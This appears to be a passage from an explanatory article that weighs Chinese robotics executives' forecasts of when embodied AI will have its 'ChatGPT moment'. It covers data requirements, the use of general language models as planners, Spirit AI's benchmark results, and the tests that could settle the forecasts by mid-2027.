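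Wang's numerical threshold is easier to test than Gao's, but it is still ambiguous. A robot that completed 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of settings and failed at everything in the rest would succeed only 64 per cent of the time overall. The threshold could also mean either that a robot always manages the same 80 tasks out of 100 or that it manages each of the 100 four times out of five. An owner could learn to rely on the first robot for those 80 tasks, but would have to check everything the second one did.

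Even a robot that met the threshold might not be widely adopted. Chen said robots would also need cheaper, longer-lasting hardware, mass production and cheap computing. Powerful computers inside the robot drain the battery, produce heat and cost money, while remote ones add delay.

Some executives reject the idea of a single breakthrough. Gao Haichuan, founder of the robot-brain company Qianjue, says robotics has no ChatGPT moment (黄, 2026, *清华博士做具身大脑拿下九轮融资，他说机器人行业不存在所谓ChatGPT时刻*). Galaxea's Gao Jiyang expects robots to spread gradually through warehouses, shops, factories and laboratories (钛媒体, *对话CEO星海图高继扬*). Han does forecast a ChatGPT moment, but he told 金融界 that models improve gradually instead of suddenly doubling in ability. He thinks the public will notice only when there is a use that people want every day.

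### Do robots develop like language models?

Developers trained language models on text that was already on the internet, but robot firms have to record most of their data. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing thinks they need 100 million hours of it.

Language models are also easy to distribute. Millions of people could try ChatGPT within weeks because they already owned a phone or computer. A robot brain is just as easy to copy, but every new user needs a robot, and a brain trained for one body may work badly in another. In *对话千寻高阳* (2026), Gao Yang told LatePost that knowledge about force and touch is hard to transfer between bodies, pointing out that a child and an adult hold a phone differently.

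Robots' mistakes are also more expensive than chatbots'. Somebody who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it and ask again, but a robot's mistake can break a glass or, as Yao told the Shanghai forum, damage a part or even the whole machine. That makes an unreliable robot harder to sell than an unreliable chatbot, and it slows learning by trial and error.

The best reply is that most VLAs begin with a network already trained on images and text, so the robot data mainly have to teach movement. Developers are also getting more out of each hour of data. On 8 December 2026 Spirit AI released Spirit v1.8, which predicted movements more accurately after 500 hours of pre-training data than Spirit v1.5 did after 5,000, according to TMTPost's *千寻智能高阳* (2026). This is the company's own comparison, and it covers prediction errors, not success rates. But a tenfold reduction in data in less than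 a year would make estimates based on today's methods look too pessimistic.

General AI models may be a bigger shortcut. Gao divides the brain into "System 2", which breaks a task into steps, and "System 1", which produces the movements. He says general models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, are already 90 or even 95 per cent usable as System 2. Astra can also do some of System 1's work, such as directing a robot to move its hand forward six centimetres and close the gripper.

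Gao compares this to using Einstein's brain to cook tomatoes and eggs. A cook just cracks the egg, but Astra works out the egg's centre of gravity and writes a program to calculate its distance from the table. It takes more than ten seconds to do what a person does in two. Gao doubts that faster computers will fully solve the delay, because the model produces its answer one word at a time. Words are also a poor way to describe how hard to squeeze the lid of an earphone case.

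Spirit AI would have little reason to exist if a general model could do everything, so Gao and Han both have an interest in finding such models' limits. Gao still takes the competition seriously. His boldest forecast is that within about half a year, around the time of his own mid-2027 milestone, a general AI company could release a model that controls a two-armed robot on wheels fairly well. Several unnamed industry insiders told LatePost that OpenAI is buying 20 million hours of robot data and designing its own robot. That would be 20 times as much data as Spirit AI hoped to have by the end of 2026.

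### How earlier forecasts turned out

Wang Xingxing has changed his forecast twice since August 2025. At that year's World Robot Conference, he said the ChatGPT moment could come in one to three years if things went well and in three to five at the slowest, according to 澎湃新闻's *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (2026). When the earliest date, August 2026, passed, Unitree's robots still needed retraining for every new task, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Wang's new range puts the earliest date two years later and the latest date six years later.

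The timing of Unitree's share sale doesn't seem to explain his caution. He had already said in July that the "ChatGPT moment" for embodied AI could come in two to three years at the earliest, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026).

Less than two months after the conference, Wang brought his earliest date forward again, by about ten months. Unitree had since tried GPT-6 on various robots and found that it worked very well. Wang said his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that the next version, GPT-7, could remove the present bottleneck in 2027. The tests give him good reason to be more optimistic, but his forecast now depends partly on a model that OpenAI has yet to release. The range has moved so much in 14 months that it is a better guide to current opinion than to when general-purpose robots will arrive.

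Han's 2025 predictions about investors and the public have held up well, but they were not about the technology. In November he said technical progress had roughly matched what he expected a year earlier, though he was judging his own forecast.

Gao, by contrast, told LatePost that he had not thought a language model trained in the usual way could do what Astra does.

He kept the same date for the milestone between September and December but narrowed his forecast. In September he described a robot that responds to speech. In December, TMTPost reports, he said that System 1 would reach its GPT-3 moment in mid-2027. The narrower forecast makes sense if general models have nearly solved planning, but outsiders will find it harder to check because they see only what the whole robot does.

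### What to look for by mid-2027

Spirit AI adapted Spirit v1.8 to its Moz1 robot and tested it in 66 unfamiliar situations, with 194 instructions and 970 attempts. The robot succeeded in 40.4 per cent of attempts without any demonstrations of the tasks. Gao acknowledged that this is low compared with today's language models. It is about half of Wang Xingxing's 80 per cent threshold, but it may be close to Gao's own, since a robot can make a reasonable attempt and still fail.

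Gao gave no number, so a fair test of his forecast needs one. If a robot has reached his milestone by mid-2027, it should at least start sensibly on most simple requests in an unfamiliar room, and complete well over 40 per cent of them. Outsiders should choose the requests, and nobody should control the robot remotely. RoboColosseum's tests without practice come close to these conditions, and a rise there from at most 13 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent on similar tasks would strongly support Gao. The progress scores matter too, because his forecast is about attempts.

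The number of demonstrations a robot needs for each new job may be the most useful test of the comparison with GPT-3, which was notable for attempting new tasks without retraining. Before Spirit AI showed v1.8 making salad, charging a computer and doing four other household jobs, it recorded 100 demonstrations of each. If its robots still need about 100 for each new household job in mid-2027, the comparison will be hard to defend. If they need only a spoken request or one quick demonstration, Gao will have been right, even if the robots often fail.

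The work events at the World Humanoid Robot Games could also test Gao's forecast if organisers revealed the job only on the day. In 2026 teams knew the type of job beforehand, although the robots had to find food placed at random in a cabinet. Robots had 20 minutes to finish several steps in a fixed order, could not skip any, and scored nothing for a step that fell short. Spirit AI's robots, running autonomously, won the office event and came second in catering, according to ifeng's promotional article *真高手不打低端局* (2026).

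If Spirit AI missed its target of a million hours of data by the end of 2026, that would suggest its schedules are optimistic. It would not refute the forecast, especially if v1.8 does need less data.

Gao's forecast for industry will take longer to check because it runs until about September 2028. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, told Lucia to watch for repeat orders and for how quickly customers recover their costs. In June Spirit AI was still working mainly on pilot projects and had no large regular orders, according to 虎嗅's *千寻智能3个月融资近50亿元 马云雷军参投 登顶具身智能基准测试全球第一* (2026).
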